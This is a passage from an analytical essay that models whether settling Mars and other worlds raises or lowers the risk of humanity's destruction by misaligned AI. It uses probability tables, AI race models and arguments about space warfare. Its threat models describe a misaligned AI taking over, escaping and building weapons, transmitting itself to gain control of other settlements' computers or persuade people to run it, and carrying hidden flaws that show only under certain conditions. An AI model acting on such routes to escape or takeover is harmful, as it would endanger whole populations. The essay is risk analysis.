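Suppose each settlement has a 10% risk of destroying them all during its transition. Afterward, each has a 10% chance of failing per century, and these failures don't spread. Adding Mars lowers the chance of getting through the transitions from 90% to 81%. But the chance that humanity still exists ten centuries later is 31% with Earth alone and 73% with Mars as well. The benefit of settling Mars outweighs the added transition risk after about 110 years. A third settlement takes nearly 1,200 years to reach that point, and a fourth nearly 12,000.

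These periods get longer if a successful transition also makes local failures rarer, as aligned superintelligence presumably would. If *p* fell to 0.1% afterwards, Mars would need about 10,500 years to make up for the risk of its transition. People who expect safe AI to solve most other problems therefore have less reason to want a second world that builds its own AI.

### How many settlements to expect

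Survival isn't the only thing people might want from space. If life on a thousand worlds is worth more than life on one, it could be reasonable to accept some extra risk to get there. The simplest way to include this is to multiply the number of settlements by the chance that they survive. For one-off transitions, the expected number left is

*n*(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If each settlement adds a chance *m* that misaligned AI destroys them all, going from *n* settlements to *n* + 1 multiplies the civilisation's size by (*n* + 1)/*n* and its chance of survival by 1 − *m*. These effects cancel when *n* equals (1 − *m*)/*m*, so the expected number of surviving settlements peaks when *n* is close to 1/*m*. If *m* is 10%, the peak is at nine or ten settlements, and the expected number surviving is 3.5. If *m* is 1%, the peak is near 100 settlements, and the expected number surviving is 37.

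Adding too many settlements past the peak is worse than never leaving Earth. With *m* at 10%, Earth alone gives an expected 0.9 surviving settlements. Thirty-four settlements give slightly more than that, thirty-five give less, and a hundred give 0.003.

Even at the peak, choosing ten settlements over one lowers the chance that anyone survives from 90% to 35%, in exchange for a larger civilisation if all goes well. Many people who understand the arithmetic would still refuse this gamble, perhaps because they think the first world matters far more than the tenth. If the value of a civilisation grew only with the square root of its size, so that four worlds were worth twice as much as one, the best number of settlements would be five.

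The result is stranger if *q* is constant. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, considers a civilisation in which *E* people or groups can each destroy it, and each has a chance *P* of doing so in any year. The civilisation's average lifetime is less than 1/(*EP*) years, so doubling *E* halves its expected lifetime.

The same reasoning applies to settlements. If there are no local failures, *n* settlements last about 1/(*nq*) centuries on average. Multiplying by *n* gives the expected total of settlement-centuries, where one settlement-century is one settlement existing for a hundred years:

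*n* × 1/(*nq*) = 1/*q*.

The expected number of settlement-centuries doesn't depend on how many settlements there are. If *q* is one in a million, humanity can expect about a million settlement-centuries, which could be one settlement for a million centuries, a thousand settlements for a thousand centuries, or a million settlements for one century.

Ord's simplest model of the value of the future gives nearly the same answer. As *High risk, low reward* states it, a civilisation that produces value *v* each century and faces a constant risk *r* per century has an expected future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century. If *v* is the number of settlements, *n*, and *r* is about *nq*, the expected value is close to 1/*q* when *nq* is small.

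Ord says that in the worst case, settling other star systems might not increase expected value, because the added risk would cancel or outweigh the benefit. The two cancel exactly if *q* is constant and there are no local failures. Settling more worlds then doesn't change the total expected value, but the value is realized sooner.

Local failures change the result for small civilisations, because a lone planet with a 10% chance of failing each century won't last close to a million centuries. The table uses Ord's numbers again, still with survivors resettling lost planets, and gives rounded results.

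| Settlements | Average lifetime in centuries | Expected settlement-centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 143,000 | 857,000 |
| 7 | 141,000 | 986,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Humanity lasts longest with six settlements, so someone who wants it to last as long as possible should stop there. Seven settlements produce more settlement-centuries in total than six, but the total hardly changes after about ten. Anyone trying to maximize that total should therefore want at least ten settlements, but has no strong reason to prefer ten to a thousand.

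All of this assumes that a spreading failure reaches everyone. Sotos advises against assuming this for civilisations on several planets and recommends modelling each planet separately, because one attack might not kill them all. If every disaster stayed on the planet where it began, each of a thousand planets would last a million centuries on average, and the expected total would be a billion settlement-centuries instead of a million.

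## Whether settlements would face separate AI transitions

All of these calculations include a separate AI transition for each settlement. That would be wrong if Earth finished its transition before any settlement could survive without Earth, because settlers would then take the result with them. It would also be misleading if settlements built their AI from the same research, because their transitions would tend to succeed or fail together.

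### Whether AI or settlement comes first

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people differ by decades. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, said in his Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that superintelligence had about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if AI companies don't slow down.

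The experts surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect a longer wait. The institute asked about commercially available AI that could outdo a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave such AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Someone who held all these views would give it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065.

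Those dates may be too late. In May, while the survey was still open, METR, which measures how long a software task AI can handle, published a result of just over three hours for a new model. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

Most dates for settlement come from Musk. In February 2026 he wrote that SpaceX could build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in less than ten years, while Mars would take more than twenty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026). He still planned to start on a Martian city in five to seven years, as Sultan reported for Reuters. By July he hoped to take as many as tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within a decade, though he admitted this was a rather outrageous number, since only about a dozen people have ever been there (Folk, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará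 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, 2026). NASA wants a permanent human presence on the Moon by 2032, according to ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026), but a permanent base could still depend on supplies from Earth.

SpaceX is more cautious when it addresses investors. Its prospectus gave no date for a Martian colony, though the company was aiming for uncrewed cargo flights as early as 2028 (Gioino, *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*, 2026). A company filing warned that settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never make money (Reuters, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, 2026). Starship, the rocket that would carry the settlers, had reached orbit by October but still had major capabilities to demonstrate (Jones, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026).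 In December, Musk said he hoped Starship would first land on Mars, without a crew, in five or six years (Kommersant, *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет*, 2026).

If Christiano is roughly right, superintelligence will arrive long before any of this is finished. The order is less certain if Musk and the surveyed experts are both right. More than three quarters of the experts' range of dates for AI falls after 2036, when there would already be a lunar city, and a Martian city founded in 2046 could be almost twenty years old before AI meets the institute's definition. But Musk's dates are for cities that can grow, and a city might grow for decades before it could make advanced chips and train its own leading AI models. Cannon and Britt's estimate of at least a century for a large Martian colony seems a better guide to when a city might be able to do that.

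Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, also expects superintelligence well before a lasting presence on several worlds, which he thinks may take many decades and possibly centuries. AI progress depends largely on computing and data, and AI can help improve itself, whereas energy and materials limit spaceflight. Garrett adds that AI will probably be a key tool for settling space. If he's right, a sudden acceleration in spaceflight would most likely result from powerful AI, so Earth would still face the AI transition first.

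### What is left if Earth goes first

If Earth's AI transition comes before people settle other worlds, the number of settlements in the formula is effectively one, and the total risk is Earth's *m*, however many settlements people later found. If the transition goes well, settlers leave with aligned AI. If it goes badly, either nobody is left to settle other worlds or the AI decides who goes.

Plans for Mars already involve taking AI along. Musk merged his AI company, xAI, into SpaceX in early 2026. Gioino points out that a colony would need robots to build its habitats and AI that could work on its own, because messages from Earth might take 20 minutes to arrive. The first Martian settlement would probably start out with AI brought from Earth.

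The total risk could still be large. According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), Christiano estimates a near 50% chance of a takeover over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. Suppose *m* for Earth is 50% and nine later settlements each add a 1% risk. The total is then 54%, and almost all of it comes from Earth's transition, so settling space changes the risk little.

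Settlements could still go through many separate AI transitions if people stopped AI development on Earth for a very long time. But Christiano doesn't expect even a slowdown. He thinks AI itself will speed up progress, according to Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. He does want AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, but that would presumably take years, not decades. A halt would have to last at least several decades for settlements to become able to build their own AI.

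The longer such a halt lasted, the more settlements would exist by the time it ended, and each would still face its own AI transition. If the halt applied only on Earth, AI developers would also have a reason to move to Mars.

Settlers might also leave before Earth's transition, as the LessWrong reader of 2012 imagined, and go too far for its results to reach them in time. A head start helps little if their ships are slow. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light needs more than 400 years to reach the nearest star. A ship ten times faster could leave 300 years later and still get there first, and a radio message would overtake both. But if the settlers' ships fly at close to the speed of light, nothing that leaves years later can catch them before they arrive.

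Finnveden thinks that interstellar travel is slow and difficult enough that very capable AI will come first, and that if people solve alignment, there will be plenty of time to find ways to make settlement safe. Stone mostly agreed but worried about haste. AI might advance technology faster than it advances people's wisdom, and a single mission able to spread from star to star by itself could start a galactic civilisation that everyone else would have to try to catch up with.

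Finally, settlements might start with aligned AI from Earth and later build new AI. Settlers can't bind their descendants to keep the AI they brought. Some groups might emigrate to get away from AI, and their great-grandchildren could decide to develop it from scratch. This matters much more if they have switched off the original AI, which could otherwise help or warn them.

### Help from the first to succeed

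Even if several settlements face AI transitions, they won't all face them at the same time. The first to succeed would have an aligned superintelligence, which could give the others a safe design, help them check their own designs, or defend them against a misaligned AI from elsewhere. Another settlement's transition would then add a separate risk only if it happened before this help arrived.

Suppose ten settlements go through their transitions at random times over 100 years. The first always counts as a separate chance of disaster. If help takes one year to reach everyone, an average of about 0.1 other transitions will happen within a year of the first, so humanity faces about 1.1 separate chances instead of ten. If help takes fifty years, the averages are about five other transitions and six chances. (For *n* settlements, with *d* as the delay divided by the whole period, the exact average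 number of chances is 1 + *nd* − *d*ⁿ.) The table gives the risk when each chance is 10%.

| Time for help to arrive | Separate chances | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 11% |
| 10 years | 2 | 19% |
| 50 years | 6 | 47% |
| Never | 10 | 65% |

A delay of a year or less is plausible within the solar system, where radio signals take minutes or hours and a spacecraft can reach Mars in months. The delay for a settlement fifty light years away is at least fifty years. The first-mover reply is therefore much stronger for Mars than for a civilisation spread over many stars.

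It also weakens as settlements multiply, because more transitions begin before help arrives. If a hundred transitions are spread evenly over a century, a one-year delay in help leaves two separate chances of disaster, and a fifty-year delay leaves 51. At 10% each, 51 chances make disaster almost certain.

Settlers would also have to accept the help. If they received a powerful AI program by radio, with a message explaining that it was safe, they would have trouble telling whether an aligned AI had sent it, because a misaligned AI would send the same message. Cautious settlers might spend years checking the program or might delete it, and either choice would lengthen the delay in the table.

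The reply also gives no reason to expect the first transition to be safer. If the first settlement to finish is usually the one that took the fewest precautions, its risk will be higher than average. A reckless settlement with a 30% risk could easily finish ahead of nine careful ones with a 1% risk each, and by then their precautions would make little difference.

### Races between settlements

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem for *n* teams on Earth racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. That team's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

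Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and beating a rival is worth its safety level multiplied by *e*. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance when the safety level is *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is

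1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

With *μ* at 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five and 80% for ten. A larger *μ*, which means skill counts for more than cutting corners, also lowers the risk.

The model has only one winner and one AI, so it describes how a race raises *m* for a single transition. This weakens the first-mover reply, which relies on there being roughly one transition instead of many. One transition after a ten-way race, with a risk of 80%, would be more dangerous than ten unhurried transitions at 10% each, which have a combined risk of 65%.

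Distance might reduce the risk from such a race. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* at 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. The risk is highest in the last case because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Earth and Mars could follow each other's progress almost as closely as two laboratories on Earth, but settlements around different stars would get news that was years old.

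Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then have no need to take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. At low values of *μ*, adding teams raises the risk in this case too.

The teams in the model know how likely their rivals are to be strong, and they act on those odds. Real settlers who had heard nothing from a neighbour for ten years might assume it was strong and hurry. But they would have less reason to race if the winner couldn't control the others. A race between distant settlements therefore makes most sense if an AI built on one world can take over the rest, which the argument already assumes.

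### Easy everywhere or hard everywhere

Nobody knows how hard it is to align a superintelligence, but the difficulty could be much the same on every world. Most of the earlier calculations instead treat transitions as independent. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. If that's because alignment is very hard, it will also be hard for a settlement on Mars.

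Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with *m* at 1% everywhere, or hard, with *m* at 50% everywhere. The average risk for one settlement is then 25.5%. The table compares settlements that share this uncertainty with settlements that each run an independent 25.5% risk.

| Settlements | Chance that all succeed, shared difficulty | Chance that all succeed, independent risks |
|---|---|---|
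| 1 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 61.5% | 55.5% |
| 10 | 45% | 5% |
| 100 | 18% | practically zero |

Ten settlements are about nine times more likely to survive if alignment is equally difficult for all of them than if its difficulty varies independently between them. When the difficulty is shared, the chance that all ten succeed is 90% if alignment is easy and about one in a thousand if it is hard, though in the hard case even two or three settlements would be in serious trouble. Shared difficulty concentrates failures in the case where alignment is hard, and if one failure is enough to destroy every settlement, additional failures do no further harm.

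For local failures, the effect is reversed. If each of ten settlements has a 25.5% chance of a local failure and the risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten is about 1 in 860,000. If the settlements instead share the same risk, which is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. Correlation is therefore worse when only one settlement needs to survive, but better when every settlement must succeed.

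Because the risks are correlated, each success also lowers the expected risk for the next settlement. Before anyone has tried, the chance that alignment is hard is 50%. After Earth succeeds, it falls to 34%, and the expected risk for a second settlement falls from 25.5% to 17%. After five successes the next settlement's risk is 2.6%, and after nine it is 1.1%. Survivors would see a run of successes whether alignment was hard or easy, but the run is still evidence that it is easy, because far more people would survive to see it in that case. New settlements still add risk, though much less than the average of 25.5% suggests, and never less than the 1% that remains even if alignment is easy.

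### Copied AI and shared research

The settlements' risks would be most strongly correlated if they all ran copies of one AI. If ten settlements run exact copies, and the AI is either aligned everywhere or misaligned everywhere, they share a single chance of disaster. Whether this makes them safer depends on whether a misaligned AI can spread between settlements. The next table gives the chance of losing all ten when *m* is 10%.

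| | Ten copies of one AI | Ten separate AIs |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI can spread | 10% | 65% |
| A misaligned AI stays where it is | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

Copying gives up nearly all the protection that several worlds provide if misaligned AI stays where it is, but it removes most of the danger they create if misaligned AI can spread. Someone who cares only about avoiding total loss should prefer copies if they think the chance of spreading is above about 15%.

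Exact copies of an AI might behave differently in different settlements, because the AI could have a hidden flaw that shows only in certain conditions, and more settlements would mean more conditions. Suppose a design has a 5% chance of such a flaw and, if the flaw is there, each settlement has a 20% chance of triggering it. One settlement then has a 1% risk and ten have a 4.5% risk. Ten separately designed AIs with a 1% risk each would have a 9.6% risk. The risk from copies grows with the number of settlements, but it can't exceed the 5% chance that the design is flawed.

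Settlements might choose to share an AI design, but they could also get copies through leaks or theft. Christiano told Patel that if a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there would be a good chance of someone leaking or stealing the system or the techniques for building it. This would make AI projects more alike, on Earth or elsewhere, but perhaps not equally safe, because the new owners could retrain the AI or remove its makers' restrictions.

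If settlements shared research but not the AI itself, their risks would be less correlated, because two settlements that relied on the same safety test might still make different mistakes in construction. Suppose there's an 8% chance that the shared research contains a fatal error, and each settlement has a further 2% chance of making its own. One settlement's risk is then about 10%. With ten settlements, the chance that at least one fails is 25%, compared with 65% if the whole risk were independent. With a hundred it's 88%, almost entirely because of each settlement's separate 2% risk. Shared research would therefore help ten settlements a great deal, but a hundred would also need to make local mistakes much rarer.

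Research can also lower the risk for everyone. Later settlements could learn from Earth's success and, as Garrett suggests, from any settlement that failed without destroying the others. These lessons would travel at the speed of light, so they could reach nearby worlds long before the next attempt.

### When settlements want different things

Shared AI and research would be most useful if settlements continued to trust one another, but their values could drift apart over time. People on Mars could still follow Earth's news and debate its politics, with a delay of some minutes. A settlement near the closest star would wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth, and its people would grow up with different problems and perhaps different ideas of what AI is for.

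Drift would make new transitions more likely. If a thousand settlements began with the same aligned AI, and each century one in a hundred rejected it and built a replacement, there would be about a hundred new transitions over ten centuries. With *m* at 1% for each, the chance that at least one would go badly is 63%. The original AI might discourage replacements or make them safer, but the settlements most likely to replace it are those that no longer trust its advice.

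Drift could also turn friendly competition into a dangerous race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with *μ* at 1 and nobody aware of anyone's capability, two teams take every precaution as long as *e* is 0.5 or less. At 0.6 the risk is 17%. Two settlements that had drifted apart for centuries might pass 0.5 without any quarrel, because each had come to dislike the future the other wanted.

A low *m* wouldn't protect settlements from this kind of disagreement. An AI could serve its own settlement faithfully and still endanger the others if its makers wanted to take their territory or make them obey. Values could drift far enough to cause this even if every transition went as planned.

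## Whether a misaligned AI in one settlement would reach the others

If each failed AI transition affected only the world where it began, a hundred failures would endanger only a hundred worlds. Garrett assumes that failures wouldn't spread, so he disagrees with Ord and Stone and thinks that living on several worlds would protect a civilisation from AI. If AI destroyed the people on one world, those on the others could survive and learn straight away from what went wrong. They could also test each stage of AI development at distant outposts, where an accident wouldn't kill everyone.

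The disasters Garrett describes would mostly stay on one planet. One is a nuclear war started by AI-controlled weapons, and the war might destroy the AI too. Another is a superintelligence that releases an engineered virus. After the virus had killed everyone on the planet, the superintelligence would still have the planet's resources and nobody to switch it off. Garrett also writes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well adapted to space travel and could spread through the galaxy despite the long journeys. He doesn't discuss what would happen if it reached the surviving human worlds.

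His paper mainly tries to explain why astronomers have found no trace of aliens, and its explanation could help his case. If AI usually destroys civilisations within a century or two, as he suggests, and then fills the galaxy with machines, astronomers should have seen some sign of them. So perhaps these AIs usually stay at home or destroy themselves. But this is evidence about AI only if the alien civilisations existed, and we'd also expect to find no trace of aliens if no other civilisation in the galaxy had ever built computers.

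The value of a test bed depends on the same assumption. Suppose an AI experiment on Mars has a 10% chance of going wrong and, whether it succeeds or fails, its lessons would cut the risk from Earth's own AI transition from 10% to 5%. Earth's total risk would fall to 5% if failures stay on Mars, but rise to 14.5% if they always reach Earth. The experiment breaks even for Earth if a failure on Mars has a 53% chance of reaching it. People on Earth can learn from the experiment only by receiving data from it, which gives the AI a possible route to Earth.

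### Radio signals and probes

A misaligned AI could reach another settlement by transmitting itself as a radio or laser signal, or by sending a probe. A signal travels at the speed of light and takes few resources to send, but someone has to receive it, and the AI then has to gain control of a computer there by exploiting a flaw or persuading someone to run it. A probe needs no receiver, but it needs energy for the launch, a way to stop, and enough equipment to build factories on arrival, possibly while the inhabitants attack it. In both cases, the AI needs a reason to expand beyond its own world, and it has to arrive before the settlement is strong enough to keep it out.

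A faster probe also gives its target less warning. Light from the launch arrives before the probe, so a settlement that noticed the launch would have the time between the two arrivals to prepare. Over the 4.2 light years to the nearest star, that is 38 years for a probe at 10% of the speed of light, less than six months at 90% and about 16 days at 99%.

Whether an AI would try to reach the other settlements is less clear. Matthew Rendall, who has written about whether space settlement would make extinction less likely, thinks an AI would need strange motives to hunt down remote settlements that had cut off contact. One reader replied that the same question arises on Earth about the Sentinelese, an isolated people on a small island in the Indian Ocean. The reader argued that if an AI would kill them to get as much material as it could for computers, it would have the same reason to go to Pluto.

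A misaligned AI that didn't care about settlers on Pluto would still leave them alone if reaching them took too many resources. But it might attack a settlement whose materials it didn't need, because the people there could one day build a rival AI.

### Attack and defence between worlds

Space favours defence if a world is easier to hold than to take, and offence if it is harder. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone accepts that war has usually favoured the defender, but expects destroying a world to be easier than defending it at the limits of technology. A hostile superintelligence could combine self-replicating probes with lasers and particle beams. It could also use strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact, or trigger vacuum decay.

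Vacuum decay is a poor weapon for an AI that wants resources, because it leaves none. Stone's argument is strongest for an attacker that wants to destroy everything, including itself. An AI that wants to use other worlds has to capture something intact, or at least leave enough material to build with, and then keep control of what it takes.

In reply to Stone, Lukas Finnveden argues that attacks from very far away are hard to aim. The attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny area, with a narrow laser beam or an accurately thrown rock, and the defender can make it miss by moving the target unpredictably. Finnveden also doubts that self-replicating machines could overwhelm an advanced civilisation, which could watch for the weapons they were building and destroy them early. He calls the point about aim just one argument and isn't very confident in it.

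The argument depends heavily on distance. An attacker at the nearest star would see a habitat as it was 4.2 years earlier, and a laser beam would take another 4.2 years to arrive. If the habitat had meanwhile changed its speed by 10 metres per second, about as fast as a sprinter, it could be about 2.7 million kilometres from where the attacker expected it, or roughly 200 times the width of Earth. Between Earth and Mars, the round-trip delay averages about 25 minutes, and the same manoeuvre would move the habitat only about 15 kilometres. A city on a planet's surface can't dodge at either distance.

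People also disagree about how far away a laser could do damage. One reply to Stone cites an estimate that lasers are effective against a target able to react only within about one light second, which is less than the distance to the Moon. But an ideal mirror eight kilometres wide could focus an infrared laser onto a spot the size of Earth from as far away as the nearest star. Making that spot a hundred times brighter than sunlight would take nearly a million times humanity's present power consumption, but only a tiny fraction of a star's output.

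The two figures don't really conflict, since the short range applies to targets that respond. The same reply suggests that people who saw a giant lens being built could attack it, or shield whatever mattered most with a much smaller mirror. But they would need to see the lens in time and be able to build the mirror.

In 80,000 Hours' *War in space*, a video from 2026, Rob Wiblin presents an analysis by the researcher Beren Millidge of a war between neighbouring galaxies, each home to a civilisation that can use most of its galaxy's energy. Millidge considers three kinds of weapon:

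- Lasers arrive without warning, but they can't change course, and the attacker has to aim them using information that will be five million years out of date when they arrive.
- Projectiles at close to the speed of light can steer towards a moving target. However, defenders can see them coming and only need to push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them.
- Invasion ships have to slow down, so they give themselves away with a bright exhaust and then face an enemy with all its industry close at hand.

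Braking is easy to see and also takes a lot of fuel. A rocket that needs ten tonnes at launch for each tonne it brings to cruising speed needs a hundred for each tonne it then brings to a stop. But only ships that stop can take territory and use it.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would have a strong advantage and that an attacker would normally use more resources in the war than it could gain. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would end up with more of them by staying in its own galaxy.

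But the defender in this analysis has moved its people into billions of habitats on random paths, with sensors far out in every direction. A young settlement might have one city, on a planet whose position anyone can calculate centuries ahead. Millidge thinks defenders have only a small advantage in conflicts between neighbouring star systems, and that a surprise attack could inflict terrible losses even on a galactic civilisation that was new and unprepared. A misaligned AI spreading between human settlements would be fighting over these shorter distances, against defenders more like that unprepared civilisation.

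In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (July 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says people keep telling him they're confident that space warfare favours the defence. Their confidence surprises him, though he isn't an expert on the physics. He worries about what he calls "locusts", value systems that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip-making AI could agree to avoid a ruinous war because it wants the resources for something else, but a locust has no such reason to compromise. If space doesn't favour the defence, a locust's neighbours would have to keep building weapons for as long as the locust did.

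So the argument that war isn't worthwhile won't deter every AI. A reader of Carlsmith's talk still put the chance of a defence advantage at about 80%, reasoning that whoever reaches resources first can protect them with a small fraction of what an attacker would have to send. But the same reader noted that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge attacks, in which case defenders would have to give them up or leave them exposed.

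Most of this assumes that the two sides are about equally strong. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a case in which they aren't. Friendly AIs guard Earth, but the governments or companies that control them have no interest in settling space. A hostile AI escapes, gathers resources that nobody else is using, and builds a laser with a beam wider than Earth or steers a large asteroid towards it. The essay concludes that defenders need to control enough resources to defeat any weapon that someone could build from the resources they leave unclaimed.

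One reader objected that a giant laser would be thin and fragile, so defenders could wreck it with a cheap projectile from Earth. The author agreed but thought an AI could build the laser further away. The objection is most convincing early on, when the AI has few resources. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that captured 1% of that output would have about twenty million times the power of all the sunlight falling on Earth. Even if holding a planet took only a thousandth of the resources needed to take it, an attacker with a million times the defender's resources would win.

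More settlements could help with this problem, because people living throughout the solar system would be more likely to notice an escaped AI while it was still small and would leave less unclaimed material for it to use. Similarly, Stone now thinks self-replicating spacecraft may be easy to defend against unless someone releases them into uninhabited space and they have time to grow. Settlement may therefore lower *s*, the chance that a misaligned AI takes a given other settlement, even though it adds places where such an AI could start.

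The attacker may already have the advantage close to Earth. *Offensive Dominance in Space*, an article by Goodman in a US Air Force journal, argues that better weapons, more manoeuvrable spacecraft and better tracking of objects in orbit favour the attacker and make conflict more likely. That doesn't contradict Millidge, because satellites in orbit are close together and easy to track. Anders Sandberg has made the same distinction, saying that people have months to move out of the way of a missile that takes months to arrive, whereas lasers, missiles and debris are all very dangerous in Earth orbit. The danger to a settlement on Mars would be somewhere between these two cases.

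A defence advantage also wouldn't protect anyone from vacuum decay, as Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out.

### Settlements that cut themselves off

Rendall thinks some settlements might survive a misaligned AI by refusing to listen to it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others might leave specifically to preserve humanity. Many would avoid contact with other worlds, partly for fear of dangerous AI. Rendall admits that this isolation wouldn't be perfect. Even the totalitarian states of the twentieth century couldn't keep everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at getting people to listen. But a settlement could use its own AI to block the signals. Other settlements might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and have no computers to infect.

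A few isolated settlements could be enough to keep a misaligned AI from destroying them all. Suppose three of ten settlements isolate themselves, and each has a 50% chance of keeping out whatever the AI transmits. If those chances are independent, there's an 87.5% chance that at least one keeps it out.

The reader who brought up the Sentinelese objected that an AI doesn't need a receiver if it can send a probe. An automated killer is far easier to send a long way than a colony of people, so an AI should be able to reach any place that settlers have reached. The reader also doubted that distances within the solar system would protect settlements much, since a present-day spacecraft can get to Pluto in about ten years, and settlements there would be more fragile than Earth. If there's a 50% chance that the AI's probes could overcome all three isolated settlements, the 87.5% drops to about 44%.

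Rendall replied that an attacker would have to project its power over a huge distance, so a settlement able to detect the probe would probably have the advantage. He made an exception for settlements that had returned to premodern conditions. These would be the easiest for a probe to destroy, even though they would also be the hardest to reach with a signal. Isolation has a milder drawback for other settlements, because one that ignores all messages also misses the warning that something has gone wrong on Earth.

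Isolation also doesn't stop a settlement from creating a misaligned AI itself. An isolated settlement is purely a backup only as long as its people choose not to build advanced AI.

### When an AI reaches only some settlements

The dispute over attack and defence may not have a yes-or-no answer. A misaligned AI might take some settlements and fail to take others, which is what values of *s* between 0 and 1 describe. A given settlement survives if its own transition goes well and no other settlement's AI takes it. Each of the other *n* − 1 settlements has a chance *ms* of producing an AI that does, so if all these chances are independent, the given settlement survives with probability

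(1 − *m*)(1 − *ms*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The chance that at least one settlement survives needs a longer calculation. If *k* transitions go wrong, each settlement whose own transition went well still falls with chance 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. All *n* are lost if every one of the remaining *n* − *k* falls, so the chance of total loss is the sum, over every *k* from 0 to *n*, of

C(*n*, *k*) × *m*ᵏ(1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ]ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

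where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* settlements from *n*. The table gives the results for ten settlements with *m* at 10%.

| *s* | A given settlement survives | At least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 35% |
| 50% | 57% | 95% |
| 10% | 82% | 99.995% |
| 0% | 90% | all but certain |

Earth alone would have a 90% chance of surviving. With nine neighbours and *s* at 50%, Earth's chance falls to 57%, but the chance that humanity survives somewhere rises to 95%. Ten settlements are better than one for humanity until *s* reaches about 60%. But neighbours that build their own AI lower Earth's chance at any *s* above zero, so people on Earth could have good reason to oppose a settlement even if it makes humanity safer.

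These figures understate the risk if the same facts decide every battle. If *s* is 50% only because nobody knows whether physics favours the attacker, a misaligned AI can take either every settlement or none, and the chance of losing all ten settlements is 33% instead of 5%.

The next table uses the 80% figure from the reader of Carlsmith's talk. It assumes a 20% chance that any misaligned AI takes every settlement and an 80% chance that each one stays in the settlement where it started. *m* is still 10%, and the table leaves out other dangers.

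| Settlements | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 20% |

Even if there is an 80% chance that failures will stay local, seven settlements are worse than Earth alone, though two are the safest number. A second settlement lowers the risk of total loss as long as the chance that failures spread is below 50%. Finnveden's estimate for an offence advantage is below 50%. Stone's original estimate of 80% for superintelligence is well above it, and would raise the risk with two settlements to 15.4%.

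The value of *s* should depend on the distance between two settlements. Suppose there are five settlements in the solar system, including Earth, and five around separate stars. Suppose also that *s* is 90% within the solar system and 5% over interstellar distances, and that the chances are again independent. Earth then has a 60% chance of surviving, and nearly all the added danger comes from its four neighbours in the solar system. Each distant settlement has an 86% chance of surviving because, although it would be among the last to receive help from an aligned AI on Earth, it would also be among the hardest for a misaligned AI to reach.

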